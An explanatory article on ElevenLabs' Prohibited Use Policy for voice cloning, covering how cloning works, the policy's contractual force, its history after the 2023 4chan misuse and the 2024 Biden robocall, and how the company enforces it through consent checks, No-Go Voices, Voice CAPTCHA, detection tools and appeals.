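# ElevenLabs' Prohibited Use Policy for Voice Cloning and Speech Generation

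## What is ElevenLabs' Prohibited Use Policy, and what does it forbid?

The Prohibited Use Policy lists what customers may not do with ElevenLabs' software, which uses artificial intelligence to generate speech and other audio. Those customers range from individuals who want a video narrated to businesses that run automated telephone agents. The policy covers impersonation, fraud, election interference and hateful content, among other things, and requires public bodies to get approval before they use the service at all. ElevenLabs earlier called it the Prohibited Content and Uses Policy, and the current version dates from 9 October 2026.

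### How the software copies a voice

Text-to-speech software uses a model trained on many recordings of speech to generate spoken audio from written text, in a voice the user picks. The voice can be a stock voice or a voice clone, a synthetic voice that the software builds from recordings of a particular person. According to ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*, the system identifies patterns in those recordings, such as timbre, cadence, accent and pronunciation, and encodes them as parameters that steer the synthesis. Because the words come from the user's text, a clone can say things the person never said.

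ElevenLabs offers two cloning products. Instant Voice Cloning leaves the model unchanged and uses the uploaded sample as a reference each time it generates speech. The clone is ready at once, but it is less reliable when the user wants speech unlike the sample, such as strong emotion from a voice recorded in calm narration. Professional Voice Cloning trains the model further on the speaker's recordings. It needs far more audio, and Limebear's guide on the company's site, *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, describes the result as virtually indistinguishable from the original speaker. The figures below come from that guide and from ElevenLabs' cloning documentation.

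| | Instant Voice Cloning | Professional Voice Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended audio | 1–2 minutes | 30 minutes to 3 hours |
| Least audio | 10 seconds in total | About 30 minutes |
| Time until ready | Moments | Usually 3–6 hours |
| Whose voice | The user's own, or another person's with consent | The user's own only |
| Check on the speaker | The user confirms having the right and consent | The user records short samples, which ElevenLabs compares with the uploaded audio |

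Ten seconds is so little audio that a voicemail greeting or one social media clip can exceed it. ElevenLabs recommends using more, but reports in its documentation that some users have had excellent results from 30 seconds.

ElevenLabs' documents disagree about the last row of the table. The *Voice cloning* page describes a live voice check in both products. However, the step-by-step guide in ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* only requires users to confirm that they have the right and consent to clone the voice, and Limebear lists the same confirmation. ElevenLabs' *Safety* page mentions technological verification only for the Professional product. On balance, these documents suggest that Instant Voice Cloning relies on the user's word.

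A cloned voice can deceive because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, especially on the phone, where they can't see the speaker. Recorded Future (2023), a threat intelligence company, found people on dark web forums discussing voice cloning as a way to impersonate executives, run callback scams (in which the victim is induced to call the fraudster), and carry out voice phishing (extracting money or passwords by phone). Voice cloning lets fraudsters commit these old frauds without a good mimic. It can also be used to deceive voters. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*, reported on an AI-generated voice that sounded like President Joe Biden and urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

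### The policy's place in the contract

The policy has legal force because customers agree to it. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)*, which also date from 9 October 2026, apply to customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A person accepts them by registering, using the service or browsing the website. The Terms make the Prohibited Use Policy part of the agreement for every service, and if the two conflict, the policy prevails. A 2025 version of ElevenLabs' separate terms for European customers also required them to follow the policy.

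The policy applies to both free users, who may use the service only for non-commercial purposes, and paying users, who may use it commercially. It also covers downloaded audio, which customers may use elsewhere subject to the Terms and the policy. For example, a customer making a short film might generate a clip of a consenting friend's voice asking for money. Generating the clip for the film is harmless, but the customer would break the contract by playing it over the phone to the friend's mother a month later.

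The Terms put most of the financial risk on the customer. Customers must indemnify ElevenLabs (cover its losses and legal costs) for claims that arise from their content or their breach of the Terms. ElevenLabs caps its liability to a customer at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid it over the previous twelve months.

As a contract, the policy mainly gives ElevenLabs rights against its own customers. Someone whose voice a stranger has cloned is not a party to it. They can report the misuse to ElevenLabs, but to get compensation they would generally have to rely on fraud, privacy or publicity law. Someone who reposts a cloned clip they found online may never have agreed to the policy.

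### The general rules of October 2026

ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* applies to everyone who uses an ElevenLabs service, whether directly, through an authorised reseller or through another company's product built on the technology. A student using a language-learning app that speaks in an ElevenLabs voice is therefore covered, even if they have never heard of the company. The policy also covers copies of the software that run offline, on a customer's own devices or premises, under a written arrangement.

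ElevenLabs reaches many of these indirect users through the businesses whose apps they use. Its *ElevenAPI Terms* of 24 August 2026 govern the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the service. The terms make developers responsible for their applications, so a developer whose app lets users clone celebrities' voices cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the users. They also attribute each request to the account whose credential it carries, even if the developer never authorised the request, unless a breach of ElevenLabs' own security obligations caused it.

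The policy covers "Input", which is what a user submits, and "Output", which is what the service generates. Both include audio, voice samples, text, images, video and music. The Terms of Service define Output as only audio and text, but the difference probably has little effect because the policy prevails if the two conflict. The policy separately covers how people use the services, the Input or the Output, so it applies to the phone call in the example above.

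Attempting to violate the policy is itself a violation. A user who uploads a politician's speech to make a forbidden voice clone has broken the rules even if an automatic block stops the cloning. ElevenLabs can therefore act against the account before a harmful recording exists.

ElevenLabs also says its categories and examples are not exhaustive. If a use poses heightened legal, regulatory or safety risk, the company may require prior approval, demand extra safeguards or restrict it, even if no clause addresses it. This lets the company respond to new kinds of abuse before it has written rules for them. But customers with unusual but legitimate projects cannot assume a use is allowed just because the policy doesn't prohibit it. They have some protection because ElevenLabs commits to considering context, including the content's purpose, when it reviews potential violations. Intent can therefore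 matter even when a rule states no exception.

### Approval for public bodies

Government Entities need prior written approval from ElevenLabs before using its services, and so does anyone who wants to make the services available to them. The approval covers only the services and uses that ElevenLabs specifies, so a city council with permission to voice its museum guides would need new approval before putting an automated agent on its tax helpline.

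The definition covers governments and public authorities at every level anywhere in the world, expressly including police, prosecutors and courts, as well as international and intergovernmental organisations. It also covers organisations that a government wholly or partly owns or controls, if they perform public functions. A state hospital would seem to qualify, but a commercial manufacturer in which a state holds some shares probably would not, because it performs no public function.

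In Digital Marketplace's *ElevenLabs* listing, Generation Digital Limited offers the platform, including voice cloning, to British public-sector buyers. Under the October text, resellers need ElevenLabs' written approval for such sales, even if the purpose is harmless.

### Impersonation and consent

For the other categories, the most informative dated statements are in ElevenLabs' companion documents: its current contract terms, a help page from August 2026 and an account of its election rules from autumn 2024. None of these reproduces the October 2026 clauses on impersonation, fraud, elections, hateful content, sexual content or child safety, which may be stricter or looser than the rules described below.

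ElevenLabs' Terms of Service allow customers to build a voice model only from their own voice or from one they have authority to share. Limebear says that cloning someone's voice without consent violates the terms, and that anyone who clones another person's voice should first get clear, documented permission.

A speaker's permission has to cover more than many speakers would guess, so a friend who agrees to "a clone for the podcast" may not have agreed to enough. Customers may not submit recordings unless they hold all the rights they need to grant ElevenLabs a perpetual, irrevocable licence over them. The licence allows the company to use the material, including voices, to run and improve its services and to develop new products, although ElevenLabs promises not to commercialise a voice on its own without permission. A customer can later opt out of having content used for training, but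 this does not undo earlier uses.

Professional Voice Cloning has a stricter rule, which forbids cloning another person's voice even with that person's consent. A studio that wants an actor's voice must have the actor create and verify the clone in the actor's own account, then share it through a private link. The stricter rule is sensible because this product makes the more convincing copy, but the product that can work from a few seconds of somebody else's speech has the weaker check.

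Even when a speaker has consented, listeners may not realise that the voice is synthetic, so ElevenLabs requires disclosure in live conversations. Its *ElevenAgents Terms*, also of 9 October 2026, govern its platform for automated agents that talk to people by voice or text. Before anyone can interact with an agent, the business that deploys it must tell them clearly that they are dealing with AI. It must also tell them that ElevenLabs and its providers process the conversation and, where recording is on, that the agent records it. If the agent places the call, the business must first obtain any consent that telecommunications law requires. The agent must open by naming the business and the general purpose of the call, and the recipient must have a way to refuse future calls. Where the law requires consent, the business must keep proof of it for at least five years.

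### Fraud

Consent and disclosure do not make fraud acceptable. ElevenLabs' documentation describes the policy as prohibiting malicious use for any illegal or harmful purpose, and the *Safety* page specifically mentions attempts to deceive or exploit others. Using a stock voice for a fake bank warning therefore breaks this rule, as does cloning a chief executive's voice to commit fraud. Fraud is hard to recognise from the audio because a request to transfer money sounds the same in a scam, a bank's training exercise and a television drama. The violation often lies in what the customer does with the recording.

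### Elections

ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024), published ahead of the US election that November, described unusually strict election rules. They banned political campaigning altogether, including promoting a candidate, issue or position and asking for votes or donations. They also banned mimicking the voices of candidates and elected officials, and disrupting elections or civic processes, including through voter suppression or spreading misleading information.

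As described, the ban on campaigning did not depend on deception. A candidate who cloned their own voice, used it to read out an accurate statement and labelled the audio as synthetic would still have broken it. The scope of the ban on mimicry is less clear. In the same document, ElevenLabs took credit for helping lawmakers to "reclaim their voices", so it evidently saw some room for officials to use synthetic versions of their own voices. The fake Biden message would have broken the policy in several ways, because it copied an elected official who was also a candidate and told people not to vote.

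### Hateful content, sexual content and child safety

Whether the policy forbids hateful content depends on context. ElevenLabs' *Are there any limits on the types of content I can listen* gave examples of what the policy ruled out before the October revision. This help page for ElevenReader, an app that reads users' documents aloud, lists violent, hateful or harassing material "outside of fictional contexts". A novelist can therefore have a bigoted character speak, but the exception for fiction does not cover a customer who sends the same lines to a neighbour as a voice message. The short wording does not settle other cases, such as a historian who wants a recording of a genuine propaganda speech. The page applies these limits even to text that a person uploads to hear in private.

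The same list prohibits threatening child safety, and the exception for fiction does not apply to that rule. Separately, the Terms of Service bar anyone under 18 from using the services, and customers of Reception, the company's answering service for small businesses, may not deploy an agent directed at children under 13.

The help page gives only a selection of examples, and sexual content involving only adults is not among them. The consent requirement still applies to any clone of a real person's voice. Using one to make a sexual recording without that person's permission breaches the Terms of Service, even if the customer never shares it.

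## How have the rules changed since 2023?

ElevenLabs has tightened its rules mainly in response to public misuse and approaching elections. It has revised the policy and also changed the product, for example by removing voice cloning from free accounts. A written rule lets the company punish a customer for a harmful clip, while a product change may prevent the customer from making it.

### January 2023: celebrity voices on 4chan

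ElevenLabs released a public test version of its software on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo's *AI Voice Simulator Easily Abused to Deepfake Celebrities Spouting Racism and Homophobia*. The software let users clone a voice from a short recording for free. By 29 January, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, were posting clips in which celebrities appeared to say things they had never said.

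Cox, who broke the story for the technology site Motherboard, described a clip in which a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. Another clip imitated the commentator Ben Shapiro making racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. One 4chan post with many of the clips linked to ElevenLabs' test version, which suggested but didn't prove that the posters had used it. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) gave stronger evidence that 4chan users were using ElevenLabs' software, reporting that they shared guides to it that explained how to find sample audio and get around the limits on free use.

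ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse the next day, without naming 4chan. It said it could trace any clip to the user who generated it, and it suggested several safeguards, including payment details, full identity checks and manual review of every cloning request. By 1 February it had chosen the payment requirement. Free users could no longer create custom voices but could still generate speech with stock voices. The company also said it would ban accounts that produced harmful content.

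According to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*, ElevenLabs blamed free, anonymous accounts for the malicious clips and expected payment to make users more cautious, though it conceded that a paywall would not always prevent abuse. A card payment can help identify a customer, but it doesn't show whether the person whose voice they upload has agreed. ElevenLabs also suggested making users read a sample prompt aloud, an idea close to its later Voice CAPTCHA, which compares an uploaded sample with a live reading.

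The company promised to release a public detection tool the following week. In June, it released the AI Speech Classifier, which estimates whether a clip came from its software.

The written rules also changed, but less. Recorded Future's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023) reports that ElevenLabs updated its "community standards" to restrict custom voices to paying users. Much of the viral material then shifted from offensive clips to comic ones, such as Biden and the podcaster Joe Rogan discussing nonsense. Some users on 4chan and Reddit complained that ElevenLabs was killing their fun. The shift to comedy made the treatment of parody more important, because a rule against all imitation of public figures would also have banned the jokes.

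### The earliest written rules

Vair's *Terms and Conditions* probably contains the oldest traceable list of ElevenLabs' prohibited uses. Vair, a British company, offered ElevenLabs' technology under these terms, which name both firms and appear to adapt an early ElevenLabs contract. The document is undated, so it may have been written after the 4chan episode. Vair may also have changed some of the wording.

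ElevenLabs' earlier list of "Prohibited Activities" banned fraudulent impersonation, harassment, discriminatory content, promoting violence against a person or group, and exploiting or harming minors. Users also needed written consent from every identifiable person in the recordings they uploaded, and they ticked a box to confirm that they had the necessary permissions. The list did not mention elections. A fake message from a politician could still break the rules on fraud or consent, but an honest campaign advertisement in a stock voice would not.

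Under Vair's version, minors could also use the service with a parent's permission, and the companies would stop using content the user removed, as far as was technically feasible. By August 2025, ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2025), which covered European customers, already contained the stricter adults-only rule and irrevocable licence found in the current terms.

The early position on public figures is harder to establish. Recorded Future says the 2023 standards explicitly prohibited users from uploading public figures' voices. But Murphy and colleagues reported that by January 2024, ElevenLabs' website allowed clones of public figures, including politicians, for humour or mockery if listeners could clearly tell they were hearing a parody. ElevenLabs may have relaxed its rule in the meantime, or Recorded Future may have been describing a ban on abusive clones and omitted an exception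 for parody.

### January 2024: the Biden robocall

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their votes for the November election. The advice was false, since people who vote in a primary can also vote in November. The state attorney general's office said the messages appeared to be an unlawful attempt to suppress votes and opened an investigation.

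It took several attempts to identify the software that had produced the voice. Murphy and colleagues, reporting for Bloomberg, obtained a recording from the attorney general's office on 22 January and ran it through ElevenLabs' classifier, which gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Other detectors classified it as a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation of a real person) but could not identify the system that had made it.

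Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, then removed background noise and silence from the recording and cut the rest into 155 segments of 250 milliseconds each, or about 39 seconds in total. Its researchers compared the call with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems and concluded that ElevenLabs' technology had almost certainly produced it. When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned version through the classifier, the result rose from 2% to 84%.

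The first result was so low because investigators had only recordings of a phone call, which lacked some of the original file's metadata and were harder to analyse. Pindrop's comparison is better evidence than the 84% score because it didn't depend on ElevenLabs' own tool and tested the call against many rival systems. Siwei Lyu, a media forensics specialist at the University at Buffalo, also ran a copy through the classifier and concluded that ElevenLabs' software was the likely source.

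ElevenLabs declined to comment on the incident, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company had traced the audio to its creator and suspended the account. Cloning already required a credit card by then, so the 2023 restriction had not prevented the fake. The requirement may have given ElevenLabs information about the account holder, but Bloomberg could not establish whether the company had shared any with the state.

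Nover's *Hello?* attributes the fake call to a political ally of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. That ally, the political consultant Steve Kramer, admitted commissioning it. Phillips's campaign, which had hired Kramer for other work, denounced the call. Paul Carpenter, a magician, said he made the recording with ElevenLabs and Kramer paid for it.

The legal proceedings lasted much longer than the company's response. In August 2024 Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million to settle with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator. The following month the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for sending the calls with a false caller ID. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. The defence argued that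 the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that the message never named Biden.

ElevenLabs' rules already prohibited the call. The parody allowance did not apply, because the call was not a joke and listeners had no clear sign that the voice was fake. But ElevenLabs did not prevent the call, and acted only after the message had reached voters.

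### February 2024: a block on candidates' voices

ElevenLabs' next change was mainly to its product. In *How ElevenLabs is Preparing for Elections in 2024*, the company introduced No-Go Voices, a safeguard meant to block clones of listed people. It first covered presidential and prime ministerial candidates, starting with those in the US and the UK. The announcement is undated, but Nover places the change in February and links it to the robocall.

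Nover describes the safeguard as a policy change that outlawed impersonation of these candidates. ElevenLabs presented it as an addition to terms that already prohibited using the platform "to impersonate or harm others". The difference matters to comedians because a block on a candidate's voice stops parody as well as fraud, even if the written rules allow parody.

In the announcement, ElevenLabs also said that political campaigning broke its terms if it involved impersonating others, creating chatbots or placing robocalls. On that wording, a party could still use a stock voice to narrate an online advertisement but could not send the same narration to voters by robocall. ElevenLabs said its terms already prohibited these methods, so the announcement may have clarified an older rule. The company also opposed misrepresenting electoral processes, voter eligibility or the value of voting.

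That same month, the FCC ruled that existing US restrictions on artificial voices in robocalls also covered AI-generated voices. A campaign that made such calls without the required consent therefore risked legal penalties as well as losing its ElevenLabs account.

### Autumn 2024: a ban on all campaigning

Before the US election of 5 November 2024, ElevenLabs announced that it had revised the Prohibited Use Policy. It cited the election as the reason and mentioned no new incident. The revision replaced the restriction on particular campaign methods with a complete ban on campaigning, so a political party's online advertisement in a stock voice now broke the rules.

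The revision also protected more politicians. February's block had started with people running for president or prime minister, but the new rule prohibited mimicking any political candidate or elected official, including a senator not up for re-election or a candidate for a town council. The announcement included no exception for parody.

ElevenLabs changed its product alongside the policy, expanding No-Go Voices to cover hundreds of politicians and celebrities and adding a classifier designed to identify political content.

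A complete ban is easier to apply than a ban on deceptive campaigning, because moderators don't have to check whether a claim is true or whether a candidate approved the recording. But it also forbids harmless uses. Nover notes that AI helped Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, deliver a campaign address from prison. Nover also mentions audio that imitated a political backer scolding the Indonesian candidate Anies Baswedan. A rule based on consent could allow Khan's address and forbid the imitation of the backer, but ElevenLabs' 2024 rule forbade both.

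ElevenLabs probably meant the ban on promoting an "issue, or position" to restrict advocacy connected with an election or another public vote, such as a referendum. It introduced the rule as one for elections, and the same announcement praised its work with "advocates". Read literally, the ban could also apply to a charity arguing for cleaner rivers, even when no vote is near.

### 2025 and 2026: public bodies and the October revision

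The history is less certain after 2024, partly because ElevenLabs does not attach a list of changes to the policy. It tells customers to check the "Last Updated" date, which shows only when the text last changed. The policy's title is also little help in dating a document, because ElevenLabs was using the current title by autumn 2024 but its *Safety* page has continued to show the older one.

The requirement that public bodies get written approval predates the October 2026 text. ElevenLabs' European terms of 4 August 2025 do not mention Government Entities in their section on permitted use. By February 2026, the corresponding section of its terms for customers outside Europe said that the Prohibited Use Policy governed Government Entities' use of the service. This suggests that ElevenLabs introduced the rule between those dates, but because the two documents cover different regions, the rule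 may already have existed outside Europe in August 2025.

ElevenLabs was open to at least some government use. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks changes to online terms, recorded "Government" being added to a list of industries on ElevenLabs' website on 29 August 2026. It also found that the general terms in force that August dated from 31 March. ElevenLabs issued new versions of the terms and the policy on 9 October.

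The notice customers get of new terms depends on where they live. Outside Europe, ElevenLabs' current terms allow amendments to take effect immediately, and the company may give notice just by changing the date on the page. Under the European terms of August 2025, customers were generally entitled to 30 days' notice of significant changes and could cancel with a refund for the unused period. German customers had at least six weeks to object.

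It is unconfirmed whether the October 2026 policy keeps the campaigning ban or the parody allowance. The best clue to the rules shortly before then is LANDR's *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services*, which the Canadian music company last updated on 19 January 2026. It bans campaigning in almost the same words as ElevenLabs' 2024 announcement, mentions Voice CAPTCHA, restricts Government Entities, and prohibits hateful material "outside of fictional contexts", a phrase that also appears in ElevenLabs' help page for its reading app.

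These similarities suggest that LANDR adapted a version of ElevenLabs' policy. If so, the campaigning ban probably lasted beyond the 2024 election. LANDR also forbids impersonating candidates and elected officials "regardless of whether authorization was obtained", and its exception for fiction covers violent and hateful material but not election content. This leaves little room for political parody. But LANDR never names ElevenLabs, and it may have added stricter terms or copied a version that ElevenLabs has since replaced.

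### Two examples under three sets of rules

The table shows how the rules apply to a comedian who publishes a clearly labelled parody of a sitting president, and to a candidate who clones their own voice for a campaign video in another language.

| | January 2024 | Autumn 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedian's parody | Allowed if listeners could clearly tell | Forbidden as announced | Unconfirmed, probably forbidden |
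| Candidate's video | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Unconfirmed, probably forbidden |

In January 2024, the comedian's label had to be clear to listeners. A caption below a video might not have been enough if others could easily repost the audio without it. A spoken introduction or an obviously absurd script would have made the joke clearer. From February, No-Go Voices could have blocked the clone even with a clear label if the president was running for re-election. The autumn revision also made the written rule stricter, because a president is an elected official and the announcement had no exception for jokes.

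Under the October 2026 text, the comedian could cite ElevenLabs' commitment to consider the purpose of the content. That might help in an appeal, but it is weaker than explicit permission. Asking the company first or hiring a human impressionist would be safer.

In January 2024, consent was not a problem for the candidate, and a translated video involved neither a robocall nor a chatbot. After February, sending the same speech by robocall would have broken the terms. No-Go Voices might also have rejected the candidate's own recordings, because the announcement described no exemption for candidates cloning themselves. By autumn 2024, the rules prohibited the video even with the candidate's consent, because it asked for votes.

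If the October 2026 policy retains the campaigning ban, the candidate still cannot make the video. If the candidate is a sitting mayor, city hall would also need ElevenLabs' written approval to use the mayor's cloned voice, even for a neutral announcement about rubbish collection.

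## How does ElevenLabs enforce the policy?

ElevenLabs checks accounts at sign-up, screens voice samples and scripts, reviews some of the resulting audio, and penalises customers who break the rules. For example, a user might want to clone a local radio presenter's voice from a two-minute recording without the presenter's permission.

### Sign-up

Before the 2024 US election, ElevenLabs said it required contact and payment information from everyone who used its cloning tools. It used these details to block accounts linked to fraud or to "high-risk geographies". An August 2025 version of its safety page limited cloning to accounts with verified billing details.

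ElevenLabs may no longer require payment for Instant Voice Cloning. *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*, an ElevenLabs sales page from April 2026, says free users can clone a voice without giving a credit card. If this is accurate, the company has reversed the restriction it introduced after the 4chan episode in 2023. Professional Voice Cloning still requires a paid plan.

This check does not show whose voice a customer plans to copy, so the person imitating the presenter passes it with a valid card and a clean record.

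### The declaration of consent

The imitator next uploads the recording and declares that the presenter has consented. ElevenLabs' guide to Instant Voice Cloning doesn't require signed permission or the speaker's contact details, so the company has nobody to confirm this with.

Where no identity check applies, this declaration proves only that someone using the account made it, and the presenter may know nothing about the clone. The declaration still has some legal value because customers also promise in ElevenLabs' Terms that their content and voice models will not violate anyone's rights. If the presenter complains, ElevenLabs can act on the broken promise without having to prove that the user planned a fraud.

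### No-Go Voices

ElevenLabs also compares uploaded samples with a list of protected voices. *Strengthening and protecting elections* (ElevenLabs, 2026) describes the list as covering public officials, political candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people. The company updates the list using current events, user reports, its own monitoring and outside intelligence.

If a sample matches, No-Go Voices should stop the user from creating the clone. According to ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?*, blocked voices become unusable. The user may also face a penalty, because attempting to break the policy counts as a violation.

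A match shows only that two voices sound alike. The speaker could be the listed person, a natural soundalike or an impressionist, and the listed person may have agreed to the clone. A looser threshold would catch more altered samples but also block more innocent soundalikes. ElevenLabs' announcements don't give the threshold or the names on the list, so public figures can't easily tell whether the list protects them. A local radio presenter is probably not famous enough to be on it.

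Another check protects some less famous speakers. In ElevenLabs' Voice Library, people can share their voices for others to use. The developer reference page *Create IVC voice* explains that if a sample matches a protected voice in the library, the new clone needs verification before anyone can use it. The user can instead add the library's version of the voice. An audiobook narrator whose voice is protected in the library therefore has a safeguard that the presenter lacks.

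### Voice CAPTCHA

In Voice CAPTCHA, the user reads a newly generated script aloud, and the system compares that reading with the uploaded sample. If ElevenLabs requires this check, someone who uploads an old broadcast to clone a presenter's voice should fail it, because the broadcast won't contain the new script and their own voice shouldn't match the presenter's.

ElevenLabs requires verification for every Professional clone. Honest users can also fail, for example because of background noise or reading a line twice. A user who runs out of attempts can try again after 24 hours or ask support staff for a reset.

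ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification* also lets users submit documents instead, but doesn't specify which ones the company accepts. This could help someone whose voice has changed through illness since they made the recordings, but the check then depends on a judgement about paperwork rather than a voice comparison.

ElevenLabs' documents are inconsistent about whether Instant Voice Cloning requires verification, and the 2026 elections post doesn't clarify this because it names no product. However, the March 2026 changelog lists a fix for the "instant voice cloning captcha", which had displayed unreadable characters in some scripts, so the check does exist for Instant clones. When a developer creates an Instant clone, the system also reports whether that voice requires verification. This suggests that ElevenLabs checks some Instant clones and accepts others on the user's word. A match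 with a protected library voice is one trigger for the check, but ElevenLabs doesn't publish a full list.

ElevenLabs concedes that a successful check guarantees only that the user was present and took part, not that the uploaded recording belongs to the user. According to ElevenLabs' *Verify PVC verification captcha*, developers can submit the user's reading as an audio file, so a fraudster might try to generate the reading with another company's cloning software. Whether this works depends on how well ElevenLabs detects synthetic speech at that stage.

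For the rest of the example, suppose that ElevenLabs doesn't require verification and the imitator's clone is ready at once.

### Moderation before and after generation

ElevenLabs says its automated systems check for policy violations, including child sexual exploitation, hate speech, scams and fraud. These systems can block some content before the software generates it, and may also classify finished audio to help staff with reviews and investigations.

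According to the 2025 safety page, when the system finds a match, it either blocks the content outright or flags it for a human moderator. A moderator can consider context that an automated filter may miss. The company also receives leads from outside threat intelligence teams, which may notice a campaign that would not be apparent from any single script.

A moderator can recognise some fraudulent scripts from the text alone, such as a message from a "bank" asking for a password. But the imitator might write, "You've won our breakfast show competition. Call this number to claim your prize," which a radio station could also say honestly. To recognise the fraud, the moderator would have to know who controls the phone number or whether the competition exists.

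Blocking a request before generation prevents the recording, whereas a later review may lead to a ban after the imitator has downloaded the file. ElevenLabs advertises "zero retention" for its text-to-speech API. If that means the company keeps no copy of the script or audio, moderators would have less to examine afterwards, although a filter could still scan the script as it arrives.

ElevenLabs acknowledges both kinds of error. Its safety page warns that safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and sometimes miss malicious ones.

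### Tracing a clip to an account

If a suspicious clip appears online, ElevenLabs can try to find out who made it. Its cloning documentation claims that the company can instantly trace all audio from its models to the user responsible, but its 2026 elections post says only that its systems aim to trace audio to the account that created it.

The cautious version is more accurate because identifying an account may not identify the person who used it. The login may be stolen, or the account may be a free one registered with a disposable email address. If the clip came from another company's app, the account may belong to the developer, who would then need records of which user made the request. Tracing can still stop further misuse, as when ElevenLabs reportedly found and suspended the account behind the Biden robocall.

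### Recognising ElevenLabs audio elsewhere

Journalists, social media platforms and listeners can't search ElevenLabs' accounts, so they need other ways to recognise its audio. The company offers the AI Speech Classifier and embeds signed C2PA metadata in generated files. In 2026 it also announced it was adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, which its free Audio Detector can find.

| Tool | What a positive result shows | Why a negative result is inconclusive |
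|---|---|---|
| AI Speech Classifier | The clip probably came from ElevenLabs | Editing or noise may have hidden the signs |
| C2PA metadata | The file carries a signed record of its origin | Re-recording or converting the file may have removed the record |
| SynthID watermark | The audio contains a hidden signal marking it as AI-generated | The clip may predate the watermark, or the signal may be too damaged to detect |

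None of these tools can show whether the speaker agreed to be cloned. An authorised audiobook and a scam call could produce the same result. A negative result also doesn't prove that a human spoke, because another company's software may have made the clip.

According to the August 2025 safety page, the classifier had 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified samples. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of ElevenLabs clips that the tool finds. At these rates, in a test of 1,000 ElevenLabs clips and 1,000 others, the classifier would find 800 of the ElevenLabs clips and wrongly flag about eight of the others.

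The same tool would be much less precise if ElevenLabs clips were rare. Among 1,000 ElevenLabs clips and 99,000 others, it would still find 800, but at the same false alarm rate it would also wrongly flag about 800, so only about half its positive results would be correct. ElevenLabs didn't state what mix of clips it used, so a journalist can't use its 99% figure to judge how far to trust a positive result on a clip from social media.

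These figures come from ElevenLabs itself and don't cover altered audio. The classifier missed the Biden robocall, for example, until Pindrop cleaned up the recording.

### Reports, penalties and referral to the police

If the presenter hears the fake competition message, they can report it through ElevenLabs' general form for violations or a separate form for people who believe someone has used their voice without consent. Anyone can also report allegedly illegal content without logging in, according to ElevenLabs' document *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The DSA is the European Union's law on online services.

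If the imitator copied the sample from a broadcast, the owner of the recording could make a separate copyright complaint. That owner may be the radio station, so the presenter might need its help. The policy sets no deadline for responding to reports.

ElevenLabs may respond to a violation by issuing a warning, removing the voice, putting the user on probation, or restricting, suspending or closing the account. If it closes an account, the customer generally loses any unused prepaid credits without a refund. On its 2025 safety page, ElevenLabs promised permanent bans for users who violated its policies. The current page mentions bans for "persistent or serious violators", which leaves more room for lesser penalties.

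Removing a clone can be effective because customers can't export it as a standalone file, so the imitator can no longer use it to generate speech. But any downloaded clips will still play, and the imitator can keep the presenter's recording and try again from another account.

ElevenLabs says on its safety page that it refers criminal and other illegal activity to law enforcement, but its policy is less definite. Under the policy, the company may disclose information where the law requires it to, or where it believes disclosure is necessary to prevent or respond to a serious risk of offline harm. A victim who wants a police investigation should therefore contact the police directly.

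### Appeals

ElevenLabs can also penalize an innocent user, such as someone who naturally sounds like a celebrity. Customers can appeal by contacting ElevenLabs, which promises to explain the appeal process when it notifies them of a penalty. Outside Europe, however, the Terms allow the company to remove content without notice.

Under its arrangements for the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), ElevenLabs must tell affected users why it acted, which law or contract term it relied on, and how to challenge the decision. Users can complain through their account and may be able to take the dispute to an outside settlement body, whose decisions aren't binding.

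On 30 September 2026, ElevenLabs' safety page still included a promise to give EU users six months to appeal, according to ConductAtlas' *EU User Six Month Appeals Window* (2026). The page had changed again by 14 October, and it is unconfirmed whether the promise remains.

For customers outside Europe, disputes that are not settled informally generally go to individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Customers can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of first accepting the Terms, and eligible cases can still go to small claims court.

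### Monitoring without a duty to monitor

ElevenLabs says it actively monitors its platform, yet its Terms disclaim any duty to monitor or review content. Both statements can be true because the company can monitor content without owing customers a contractual duty to do so.

The Terms still let ElevenLabs remove content for any reason and suspend an account if it decides that the content is reasonably likely to break the rules. But the company could reduce its monitoring without breaching the Terms. A customer whose voice another user cloned would struggle to argue that ElevenLabs had contractually promised to prevent the cloning.

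The disclaimer doesn't cancel ElevenLabs' duties under legislation. For example, the company must still follow the DSA's rules on handling reports of illegal content, even if it has no contractual duty to look for such content itself.

### Missing enforcement figures

ElevenLabs appears to have published no figures for bans, removals or appeals. It says it publishes transparency reports under the DSA that include information on content moderation, but none is easy to find. The DSA requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

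Some other AI companies publish basic enforcement figures. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. A ban count alone doesn't show how well a company enforces its rules, since it may rise when misuse increases or when detection improves. More useful figures for ElevenLabs would include how many reports of unauthorised cloning it upheld, how quickly it acted, and how many penalties it reversed on appeal.

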